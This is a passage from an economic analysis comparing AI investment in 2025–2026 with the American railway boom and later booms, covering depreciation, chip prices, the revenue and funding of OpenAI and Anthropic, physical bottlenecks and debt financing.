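| AI if growth slows to 20% a year | 0.14 | 0.2 | 41% |
| AI if spending stops growing | 0.14 | 0 | 100% |
| AI at its 2025 pace, if assets lose value twice as fast | 0.28 | 0.7 | 29% |
| AI at 20% growth, if assets lose value twice as fast | 0.28 | 0.2 | 58% |
| Railways | 0.025 | 0.05 | 33% |

In this example, AI assets lose value more than five times as fast as railway assets, yet a smaller share of AI spending goes to replacement. The AI industry bought most of its assets very recently, so it has few old ones to replace. The railway figure is close to the historical record, since Ulmer's gross and net totals for 1870–1890 imply that replacement took about 35% of American railway spending.

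Correcting for asset life therefore raises AI spending relative to railway spending, at least for now. If 17% of AI spending is replacement, Goldman Sachs' figure of 1.8% of GDP for 2026 becomes 1.5% in net investment, about the same as the railways' net average. If AI's assets lose value twice as fast, it becomes 1.3%. The AI figures are for the newest year of the boom, which is also its largest.

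The true replacement share is probably somewhat higher than 17%, because the companies also own older assets. According to Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble*, American technology companies' net physical assets rose by more than $215 billion in a year to nearly $700 billion. That is growth of about 44%, well below the growth in spending. Using 0.44 for *g* gives a replacement share of 24%.

Kedrosky's objection becomes much stronger once growth slows. If spending levels off, the stock of assets keeps growing for a while, and a larger and larger part of each year's budget goes to replacing it. With *d* at 0.14 and spending held constant from the end of a 70% boom, the replacement share after *t* years is

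1 − 0.83 × 0.86^*t*

It rises from 17% at first to 47% after three years, 61% after five and 82% after ten, eventually approaching the 100% in the table. In practice, replacement costs might rise more suddenly, because companies bought so many chips at about the same time. If chips work well for five or six years and then need replacing all at once, replacements for 2026 purchases would be due in 2031 and 2032.

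AI data centers lose value faster than railways. At those loss rates, a dollar spent on railways is still worth about 78 cents ten years later. A dollar spent on an AI data center is worth about 32 cents, of which 25 cents is buildings and power equipment and 7 cents is chips. Fox similarly argues that Americans still use fiber-optic cable from the 1990s and some railway infrastructure from 1873, but that 2025's chips will probably be of little use a decade later.

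That calculation favors the railways too much in one respect, because track can last for decades without being useful, and some of the track that did last was a poor investment from the start. Kedrosky told Thompson that railway companies eventually abandoned roughly half of the track miles they built in the peak periods of the mid-19th century. According to Ahamed, barely 100 of the 350 American railroad companies were paying dividends by the fall of 1872.

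### What a dollar buys

Spending as a share of GDP also doesn't account for changes in price. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 1.49× a year, AI spending that stayed at 1.8% of GDP would buy much more computing power each year.

Railways had no comparable fall in costs. Ulmer's index of railway construction costs rose about 9% between 1871 and 1873, so the same spending would have built slightly less. Comparing the two booms by spending therefore understates how fast AI's capacity is growing relative to the railways'.

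After decades of decline, prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to official data reported in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. If the prices of everything the four largest hyperscalers bought had risen at that rate for a full year, their 84% increase in spending would have been a 63% increase in quantity.

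Both sets of figures can be right. The official index covers ordinary computers as well as AI servers, and its figure is for a single quarter during a memory chip shortage that has made all of them more expensive. Epoch AI's figure compares the peak speed of successive AI chips and includes the switch to Blackwell.

Spending on buildings needs a separate correction. Epoch AI notes that data centers have become more expensive to build, so the amount of construction has grown more slowly than the spending on it. Building costs affect total capacity less than chip prices do, because buildings are a smaller part of the total cost than chips.

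Falling computing prices let a company add more capacity per dollar, but they also reduce the value of the chips it already owns. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips today and another $100 in three years, with performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year. The second purchase provides 3.3 times as much computing power as the first, bringing the company to 4.3 times its original capacity. By then, a buyer could replace the first batch for about $30, so if the market values old chips by their performance, the company's $200 of spending has left it with chips worth about $130.

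An analyst has to avoid counting this loss twice. A three-year-old chip that still works performs as many calculations as it did when new, so a measure of computing capacity should subtract only chips that fail or that their owners switch off. A measure of wealth should also account for better chips, and improvement at 1.49× a year would alone cut the value of existing chips by about a third annually. That is faster than the 20% assumed above, but the recent rise in used-chip prices shows that this decline isn't happening during the shortage.

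## Comparing AI companies' revenue and funding with earlier fast-growing firms

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so other companies account for most of the compute and capital expenditure in the earlier comparisons. The developers' own revenue and funding from investors determine how much compute they can rent. Revenue is also more direct evidence that customers will pay for AI than a new data center, which shows only that someone expects them to.

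### The fastest companies before 2026

In fall 2025, OpenAI was reportedly projecting that its revenue would grow from $13 billion that year to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* compared this projection with the records of American companies over the past fifty years, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers.

Four companies had gone from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in revenue in three years: Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018), and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose revenue jumped in 2021 because of the pandemic. OpenAI had passed $1 billion in 2023 and was about to pass $10 billion. Only Moderna had clearly grown from $1 billion to $10 billion faster.

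Epoch AI couldn't find any company that had grown its revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Tesla and Meta came closest among American companies, at seven years, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Companies this large rarely double their revenue in a year. Epoch AI found only three that had: Gilead Sciences with a new hepatitis C drug, Cheniere during a spike in gas prices, and Nvidia, which did it twice during the AI boom. Gilead's and Cheniere's revenue leveled off and fell over the next two years.

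Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenue. It relied largely on AI models to suggest cases and checked some of them by hand, so it could easily have missed companies, and it did miss Enron. The energy trader reported revenue of $13 billion in 1996, $40 billion in 1999 and $101 billion in 2000, growing faster than Tesla, Meta or ByteDance. These figures are misleading because Enron counted the full value of the energy it traded as revenue, whereas a broker would have counted only its fee. But even by these figures, Enron took four years to grow from $13 billion to $101 billion, so OpenAI's projection would still be a record.

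### What happened next

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $30 billion. By August it was about $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). Most of the increase came from Anthropic, whose run rate rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. In 2025 the company had projected a run rate of around $26 billion for 2026, according to *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (The Tech Portal, 2025), but its run rate passed $30 billion in April.

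The latest figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus, reported in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026), and from people familiar with OpenAI's finances, quoted in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

| Run rate, billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
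| August 2026 | 65 (end of July) | 40 | 105 |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | 50 | 121 |
| End of October 2026 | 81 | About 50 | 131 |
| End of November 2026 | Not disclosed | 50 | |

Both companies' growth has slowed. Anthropic's run rate grew sevenfold in the first seven months of the year but only 25% in the next three, a pace of about 2.4× a year. Its quarterly revenue growth also fell, from over 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. That is still a pace of 4.6× a year, but quarterly revenue averages over three months, so it reflects a slowdown later than the run rate does.

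OpenAI's run rate hasn't grown since September, and in November it was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Hindustan Times attributes this largely to the disappointing debut of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

It is too early to say that the boom is ending. OpenAI's revenue growth sped up in the third quarter while Anthropic's slowed, and the reverse happened in October, which suggests that part of the change came from customers switching between them. Investors had cut their forecasts of Anthropic's year-end run rate to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, but the company passed that figure in October. The two companies' combined run rate is still growing fast enough to double in six to nine months.

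### Converting run rates into full years

The older companies' figures are for full years, and a fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its annual revenue. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days' usage fees by 13 and a month's subscription fees by 12, then adding the two. At the end of 2025 this gave about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

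Anthropic reported $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. If it only maintains October's pace for the rest of the year, the fourth quarter will add about $20 billion, for a total of roughly $54 billion.

OpenAI's total for the year is harder to estimate. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter and, judging by the losses and margins in Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, about $6.7 billion in the second. If its run rate stays at $50 billion, it will bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth. First-quarter revenue was presumably at least as high as in the third quarter of 2025, when it was about $3.4 billion. Together, the four quarters come to at least about $33 billion.

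The table compares these estimates with figures for the fastest-growing earlier companies. Only some of the older figures are in 2024 dollars, but this makes little difference over such short periods.

| Company | Years | Revenue (billions of dollars) | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 2020–2021 | 0.8 to 18.5 | 23× |
| Anthropic | 2025–2026 | 4.6 to about 54 | 12× |
| OpenAI | 2025–2026 | 13 to at least 33 | 2.5× |
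| Enron | 1999–2000 | 40 to 101 | 2.5× |
| Google | 2002–2005 | 0.44 to 6.1 | 2.4× |
| Gilead | 2013–2014 | 11 to 25 | 2.3× |
| Nvidia | Two years to January 2025 | 28 to 130 | 2.2× |
| Cheniere | 2021–2022 | 16 to 33 | 2.1× |
| ByteDance | 2019–2024 | 10 to 100 | 1.6× |
| Tesla and Meta | Seven years each | 10 to 100 | 1.4× |

Only Moderna grew faster than Anthropic, but it started with less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and was selling a vaccine during an emergency. Moderna's revenue had fallen to about $3 billion by 2024. Anthropic's ranking doesn't depend on the fourth-quarter estimate, because its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its revenue in the same months of 2025.

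OpenAI has a narrower claim to a record. It is growing at least as fast as any company on the list that started with more than $10 billion in revenue, but only slightly faster than Gilead did, and Enron's reported revenue grew as fast from a base three times as large.

Neither company has yet grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Their combined run rate passed $100 billion in August, but that figure adds the revenue of two companies and scales up a short period to a full year. OpenAI passed $10 billion in 2025, so it would have to reach $100 billion by 2028 to do it in three years.

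Comparing run rates with annual revenue can exaggerate how fast AI companies are growing relative to earlier firms. In April 2026 Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* compared a $21 billion rise in Anthropic's run rate over one quarter with a rise of less than $6 billion in Google's annual revenue over three years, and reported that Anthropic had gained nearly four times as much. Anthropic's actual revenue rose from about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Multiplying both figures by four gives a gain of about $11 billion a year, while Google's gain was worth about $9 billion in today's money. By this measure, Anthropic still gained roughly as much in one quarter as Google did in three years.

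Inflation matters more when a test uses a fixed threshold. Epoch AI lists Google as passing $10 billion in revenue in 2005, when Google took in only $6.1 billion, so Epoch AI appears to have adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment, recent companies would reach each threshold more easily. Even with the adjustment, they have an advantage because the economy has grown in real terms.

### Sales through cloud companies

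Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer buys access to Claude models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales.

Anthropic's accounting has a modest effect on its revenue, whereas Enron's made its revenue many times larger. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The fees it paid to these companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when its entire budget for sales, marketing and partnerships was $120 million. The fees were therefore $2.7–2.8 billion, or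 about 17% of revenue. Subtracting them from revenue would reduce Anthropic's growth over the year from 14-fold to 12- or 13-fold.

The difference matters more for ranking the two companies. Early in 2026, Epoch AI predicted that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. In April it seemed to have done so, with a run rate of $30 billion against about $25 billion, but deducting 17% from Anthropic's figure would have left the two companies level. The same deduction from Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion leaves $67 billion, well ahead of OpenAI.

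Adding the two companies' revenue together avoids mistaking a change in market share for growth in the market. It also gives a lower growth rate than Anthropic's alone, since the combined run rate rose 4.4-fold in the first ten months of 2026 while Anthropic's rose ninefold. But it is unfair to compare the size of two companies' combined revenue with that of Google or Gilead alone.

### Standard Oil and the wartime contractors

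A fifty-year search leaves out most of business history. Axios looked for companies in any industry or era, including oil and wartime manufacturing, that had grown as fast as Anthropic, and found none. But it gave no revenue figures for the older companies. For Standard Oil, it cited the 34 years John D. Rockefeller took to build a near-monopoly, which reflects market share rather than revenue.

A rough calculation supports the conclusion. By the usual estimates, Standard Oil refined about a tenth of America's oil in 1870 and nine-tenths by 1880. American oil production rose about fivefold over the same period, so the company's output grew roughly 45-fold in ten years, or about 1.5× a year. Much of that growth came from buying competitors, and oil prices fell, so revenue from its own expansion must have grown more slowly.

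A typical wartime aircraft maker's sales probably grew about as fast as OpenAI's in 2026. The industry's output grew 2.4× a year between 1940 and 1943, and some manufacturers must have beaten that average. Sales at General Motors, the largest military contractor, grew much more slowly, from about $2.4 billion in 1941 to $4.3 billion in 1944.

Earlier companies such as General Motors rank higher when revenue is measured as a share of GDP. General Motors' sales in 1944 were about 2% of American GDP, while Anthropic's revenue in 2026 will be less than 0.2%.

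### Funding rounds and valuations

Before the AI boom, the largest private funding round was probably the roughly $14 billion that the Chinese payments company Ant Group raised in 2018. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 (Small, 2026, *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months*) and another $65 billion in May. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March (Your AI Reference, 2026), more than six times Ant's round after adjusting for inflation.

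Anthropic then set the record for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. In November it and its founders sold about $81 billion of shares. The previous record was $75 billion, set in June by SpaceX, which also develops AI. The next largest IPOs were SK Hynix, a memory chipmaker, at $26.5 billion in July and Saudi Aramco, an oil company, at $25.6 billion in 2019, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, Anthropic's IPO was about 2.5 times as large as Aramco's, the largest before the boom.

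About $2 billion of the $81 billion went to Anthropic's founders for their shares. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company would therefore receive about $105 billion before fees.

The gap between promised and paid funding can be much wider. According to Hindustan Times, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October and promised up to $15 billion more if the company met certain conditions. Google had invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion tied to performance targets. Anthropic had therefore received only about $41 billion of a possible $76 billion from the two companies. A company may also raise less than it seeks. OpenAI recently cut both the size of its newest round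 and the valuation it was seeking, and by mid-November it had completed only an initial $11 billion.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's fundraisings are the largest on record for single companies, but earlier booms raised more relative to the economy. Anthropic's total funding rose from $27.3 billion in December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*, to $141.1 billion by the end of June. That increase, plus Anthropic's $105 billion from November and OpenAI's $133 billion, brings the two companies' total for the year to about $350 billion, or 1.1% of US GDP. British railway companies raised about 5% of national income a year for six years in the 1840s, although that figure covers a whole industry rather than two companies.

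Valuations are a poor measure of how much capital a company has accumulated, because they apply the price of the few shares investors bought to all the shares that exist. Anthropic's valuation rose by $585 billion between February and May, from $380 billion to $965 billion, but investors put in only $65 billion in the May round. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, which is extraordinary for a company founded in 2021 but not a record for a debut, since SpaceX ended its first day at $2.1 trillion.

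### How much of the money stays

A company that spends all its revenue on rented compute accumulates neither cash nor chips. It gets trained models, but these lose much of their value once a competitor releases a better one.

At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly as much as the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to figures quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Customers had therefore paid for almost everything it had spent, and investors had covered the remaining $9.4 billion. Most of the company's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge rather than money spent. It recorded the charge because it had borrowed money that lenders could convert into shares, and the shares became more valuable.

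Almost all of the cash, however, came from investors rather than profits. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. Tom's Hardware reported that its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.70 in the third quarter. One reason was that Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute through short-term deals, which cost much more than long contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

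OpenAI is spending investors' money much faster. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. The more than $130 billion still on its balance sheet at the end of September came from investors. Its revenue is a good measure of demand for its products and of how much compute it can afford to rent, but the company isn't accumulating any of that revenue.

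Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A year's revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion would cover that year's commitments and leave about $10 billion for everything else. As of June, Anthropic's customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and many can leave with little or no notice.

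## Judging whether the pace will last

Most of the rise in AI investment as a share of US GDP came after mid-2024, whereas annual investment in American railways stayed above 2% of GDP for two decades. A short burst of growth can mislead people who plan around it, as the surge in internet traffic in the mid-1990s misled telecoms companies.

Claims that AI is the largest buildout in history, such as the one in Mint, often rely on Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 2025–2032 and so assume that the pace will last.

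### The $10.3 trillion projection

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that companies will spend $10.3 trillion by 2032. Of that, $7.5 trillion would pay for the 183 GW he expects them to complete by then, at $41 billion per gigawatt. The other $2.8 trillion or so would go toward another 118 GW that would open later and eventually cost $4.8 trillion.

Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.3 trillion a year. That is 3.63% of GDP if American GDP averages about $35.5 trillion a year over the period. It would reach that average by growing a little over 4% a year in current dollars from 2025, which is a reasonable assumption.

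The projection rose so much in six months because of the later projects. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft multiplied 200 GW by the same $41 billion per gigawatt and got $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP. The September draft has fewer gigawatts opening by 2032, and without the $2.8 trillion for later projects, its projection would be only about 2.6% of GDP.

Companies may not build everything they plan. The table shows what happens if they spend only part of the $10.3 trillion and GDP stays the same.

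| Share of the projected spending | Total (trillions of dollars) | Average share of GDP | Compared with his railway average (2.24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 3.6% | Well above |
| Two-thirds | 6.9 | 2.4% | Slightly above |
| 62% | 6.4 | 2.24% | Level |
| Half | 5.2 | 1.8% | Below |

AI investment therefore falls below railway investment as a share of GDP if companies build less than about 62% of the projects, or less than 69% if the railways averaged 2.5%, the top of the usual range. This comparison still favors AI, because it sets eight boom years against a 21-year railway average that includes a long slump. Railway investment averaged 2.7% of GDP over the nine years from 1870, and companies would need to build 74% of the AI projects to match that.

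Delays would also lower the average, to about 2.2% of GDP if companies built everything but took 12 years instead of eight.

The projection also requires spending to rise well above its current level. AI investment in the United States was about 0.7% of GDP in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026, using roughly Goldman Sachs' definition. To average 3.63% over the eight years, it would have to average 4.4% from 2027 through 2032. Matching the railways' 2.24% would require an average of only 2.6% over those six years. Van Nieuwerburgh's own estimate for 2026 is already about 4%, so by his figures the remaining increase is much smaller.

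The buildout could still set a record even if growth in capacity slows sharply. The United States has about 57 GW of data centers, according to CNA, so adding 183 GW in seven years would require growth of about 23% a year. The power needed by the world's AI chips roughly doubled in 2025.

AI companies may find it harder to bring in enough revenue than to secure enough power. CNA reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the AI industry needs about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the return investors expect. He calculates that this would require growth of roughly 80% a year from the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic bring in together. This overstates the growth needed, because other companies also sell AI. But $3.7 trillion is still a lot for one industry to collect. It would equal about 9% of American GDP in 2032, though foreign customers would pay some of it.

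### How long developers can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of its compute. If their compute grows by a factor of *a* each year and the world's by a factor of *w*, their share after *t* years is

share = starting share × (*a* ÷ *w*)^*t*

The first row below is Epoch AI's illustration. It starts the two companies at 20% of the world's compute, the top of Epoch's estimated range for the end of 2025, and assumes their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. The second row lowers the world's growth to 2.5×, the recent growth rate of chip sales.

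| Growth of world compute | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |
| 2.5× a year | 20% | 32% | 51% | 82% | Over 100% | |

In the second case the two companies pass 80% in three years instead of five, and quadrupling again in the fourth year is impossible.

The practical limit probably comes sooner. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves. If they kept all of it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no room left to grow after about four years in the first case and two and a half in the second. This limit isn't strict, since Google already rents chips to Anthropic.

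After that, the developers' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. OpenAI's growth may slow before it reaches that limit. The company forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 GW by the end of that year would mean its power capacity growing 2.5× a year, down from about 3× in 2024 and 2025. Better chips would raise compute growth to perhaps 3.3× a year.

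### Money, power and chips

Keeping the industry's compute growing at 4× a year would quickly become unaffordable. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, spending has to grow 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7×, a year. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of roughly $1 trillion in AI capital expenditure in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of America's current GDP.

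Compute would keep growing even if spending growth slowed. Suppose spending went flat after a year in which the world's compute had tripled, while chips kept improving at the same rate. Compute would double the next year, then grow by factors of about 1.7 and 1.6 in the two years after that.

Goldman Sachs' baseline is between these cases. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that this baseline has AI capital expenditure rising from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Spending would set a record in dollars but grow only 16% a year. With better chips, compute sold would grow about 1.7× a year, compared with about 2.5× recently.

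Physical limits are harder to estimate. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that power would probably constrain the largest training runs first, followed by chip production. It still expected runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations to be feasible by 2030. A run that size would be 400 times the size of the Grok 4 run. Reaching it would require growth of about 3× a year, so developers could get there even if they slowed down.

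Some of the study's power estimates already look low. Its central estimate was that power demand from American AI data centers could grow 47% a year, to about 30 GW by 2030. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW, and the United States receives more than half of all AI investment. Epoch AI warned that its estimate was arguably conservative because it relied on utilities' existing growth plans.

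Builders still can't get a large power station quickly. The study found that the most recent American stations above 3 GW took about five years to build, and that a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a reform intended to cut the wait for a grid connection from several years to about 90 days. But AEI's *AI infrastructure is a new asset class* points out that the commission can't speed up permits for transmission lines or build new power stations.

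The 2024 study identified two bottlenecks in chip production: high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. It estimated that manufacturers' expansion plans would allow a single training run to use about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Production also depends heavily on one company, Taiwan's TSMC, so a war or blockade could end the boom regardless of demand.

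### From cash to debt

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers from the cash their businesses generated. Their capital expenditure was about $97 billion in 2020, but Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 it will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and outside investors.

His March draft cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers will need $2.9 trillion for additional compute between 2025 and 2028, and that outsiders will provide more than half of it. About 60% of the total would be equity and 40% debt, with most of the debt coming from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. Much of the borrowing may not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. The draft also cites the rating agency Moody's, which found that hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of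 which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

Meta is financing its Hyperion data center mostly with debt. It sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's expected cost of $30 billion.

Meta will rent the site through five consecutive four-year leases, starting in 2029. It can leave part of the site when a lease ends, but the joint venture would then sell that part, and Meta would have to cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum. Lenders get something close to a 20-year commitment, while Meta's balance sheet shows neither the future leases nor the guarantee. In return, Meta indirectly pays at least one percentage point more in interest than it would on its own bonds, or more than $5 billion over the life of the debt.

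Hyperion's cost works out to $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the $13 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for buildings and power equipment alone, so the debt mostly pays for the parts that last longest. He notes that hyperscalers usually buy the computing equipment with their own money, which reduces the risk that a 20-year loan will last longer than the chips it paid for. But the buildings and power equipment are worth much less if nobody wants to put new chips in them.

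Bond investors showed some concern in the summer of 2026. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 8.55% of the insured amount per year in late July, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, as traders commonly assume, that price implies a 14% chance of default each year, or roughly 50% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers charge extra for bearing the risk. The hyperscalers are much safer borrowers, but the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had also reached its highest level in years.

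### How earlier booms ended

American railways depended on debt much more than AI does. Ahamed estimates that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction boom. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a second transcontinental line, the Northern Pacific, but by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railway his depositors' money, and his bank failed that September. Within two years, a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

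Telecoms companies in the 1990s relied on bonds, bank loans and new shares. Home buyers in the 2000s took out mortgages, which banks packaged into securities and sold to investors. Spending fell by well over half in all three booms. The figures for track and housing are rounded.

| Boom | Measure | Peak | After the fall | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | New track per year | 7,400 miles (1871) | 1,700 miles (1875) | 77% in four years |
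| US telecoms | Capital expenditure of public companies | $121 billion (2000) | $49 billion (2002) | 60% in two years |
| US housing | Residential investment as a share of GDP | 6.6% (2005) | 2.5% (2010) | 62% in five years |

A 60% fall from the 2026 level would return American AI investment to about 0.7% of GDP, where it was in 2025. But if the fall took two years and chips kept improving 1.49× a year, each dollar would buy 2.2 times as much compute by the end, so annual compute sales would be only about 11% lower. A financial crash could therefore end record spending while the stock of compute kept growing, though much more slowly.

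The railway network also kept growing after 1873. Ahamed says the crash set it back by about five years, and two smaller booms followed, each ending in a bust. Wachter and Wachter report that American track reached 164,000 miles in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. Railways later abandoned about 63% of that peak mileage, mostly because of competition from cars and highways.

AI companies have some protection that the railways lacked. The largest spenders have profitable businesses in advertising, retail and software, so they could keep building from their own cash if lenders withdrew. But they would have to hold their spending flat or cut it until their cash flow caught up. Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't think a crisis is imminent, though he told Columbia Business School that buildouts this large are hard to time and often end with too much debt and some failed investments.

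### The case for continued growth

People who predicted a slowdown in AI have mostly been wrong so far. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts' forecasts were closer but also too low.

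Spending forecasts have had the same problem. *The AI Power Surge*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, based its scenarios on the dot-com boom, the spread of personal computers and the Second Industrial Revolution. In its most aggressive scenario, cumulative capital spending reached $2.35 trillion by 2030. If Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027 is right, the five hyperscalers will have spent about $1.8 trillion between 2024 and 2027, even after subtracting $155 billion a year as unrelated to AI.

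This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent slowdown, but it covers only 18 months of one boom, so it can't show how well forecasters would predict the boom's end. Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, so projections that start from announced and planned projects, such as Van Nieuwerburgh's March estimate, may be too high.

Wachter and Wachter take a different approach and ask what companies must believe to spend this much. In their model, AI productivity suddenly jumps by a factor of *m*, which makes it worthwhile to own *m* times as much capital. Companies start with capital *K*, a fraction *d* of which wears out each year. In the first year they buy (*m* − 1)*K* of new capital and replace *dK*. In each of the next three years they replace *dmK*. Their total investment *I* over four years is therefore

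*I* = *K*(*m* − 1 + *d* + 3*dm*)

and solving for *m* gives

*m* = (*I* ÷ *K* + 1 − *d*) ÷ (1 + 3*d*)

They set *d* at 25% and assume that the $155 billion hyperscalers spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out capital, so *K* is $620 billion. With $2,452 billion of investment in 2024–2027, *m* is about 2.7, which means the spending makes sense if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

Nearly half of that investment is their estimate for 2027, which no company has confirmed. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives about 2. The result also reflects only what managers seem to believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be caught in a bubble, or that each company could be investing as if it will win a market that they can't all win.

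For later years, the model assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards | Compared with 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | $441 billion | 60% lower |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion | 9% higher |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion | 2.9 times as high |

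The chances are assumptions chosen to represent maximum uncertainty, so they aren't evidence about which scenario is likely. The investment column is more informative. In the moderate scenario, spending falls as far as it did in the telecoms crash, even though AI becomes 2.7 times as productive and nobody makes a mistake. It falls because once companies have the capital they want, they only need to replace what wears out. Keeping investment near its 2027 level would take another productivity jump as large as the first.

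AI could also loosen the limits on its own growth by enlarging the economy or speeding up research. Even the 58% of extra GDP in the singularity scenario would pay for only 58% more AI spending at a constant share of GDP, while growing compute 4× a year requires spending to rise about 170% in the first year alone. Faster chip research would help more. If AI raised the improvement in performance per dollar from 1.49× to 2× a year, spending would have to double each year instead of growing 2.7×. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then reach $8 trillion in 2030 instead of $19 trillion.
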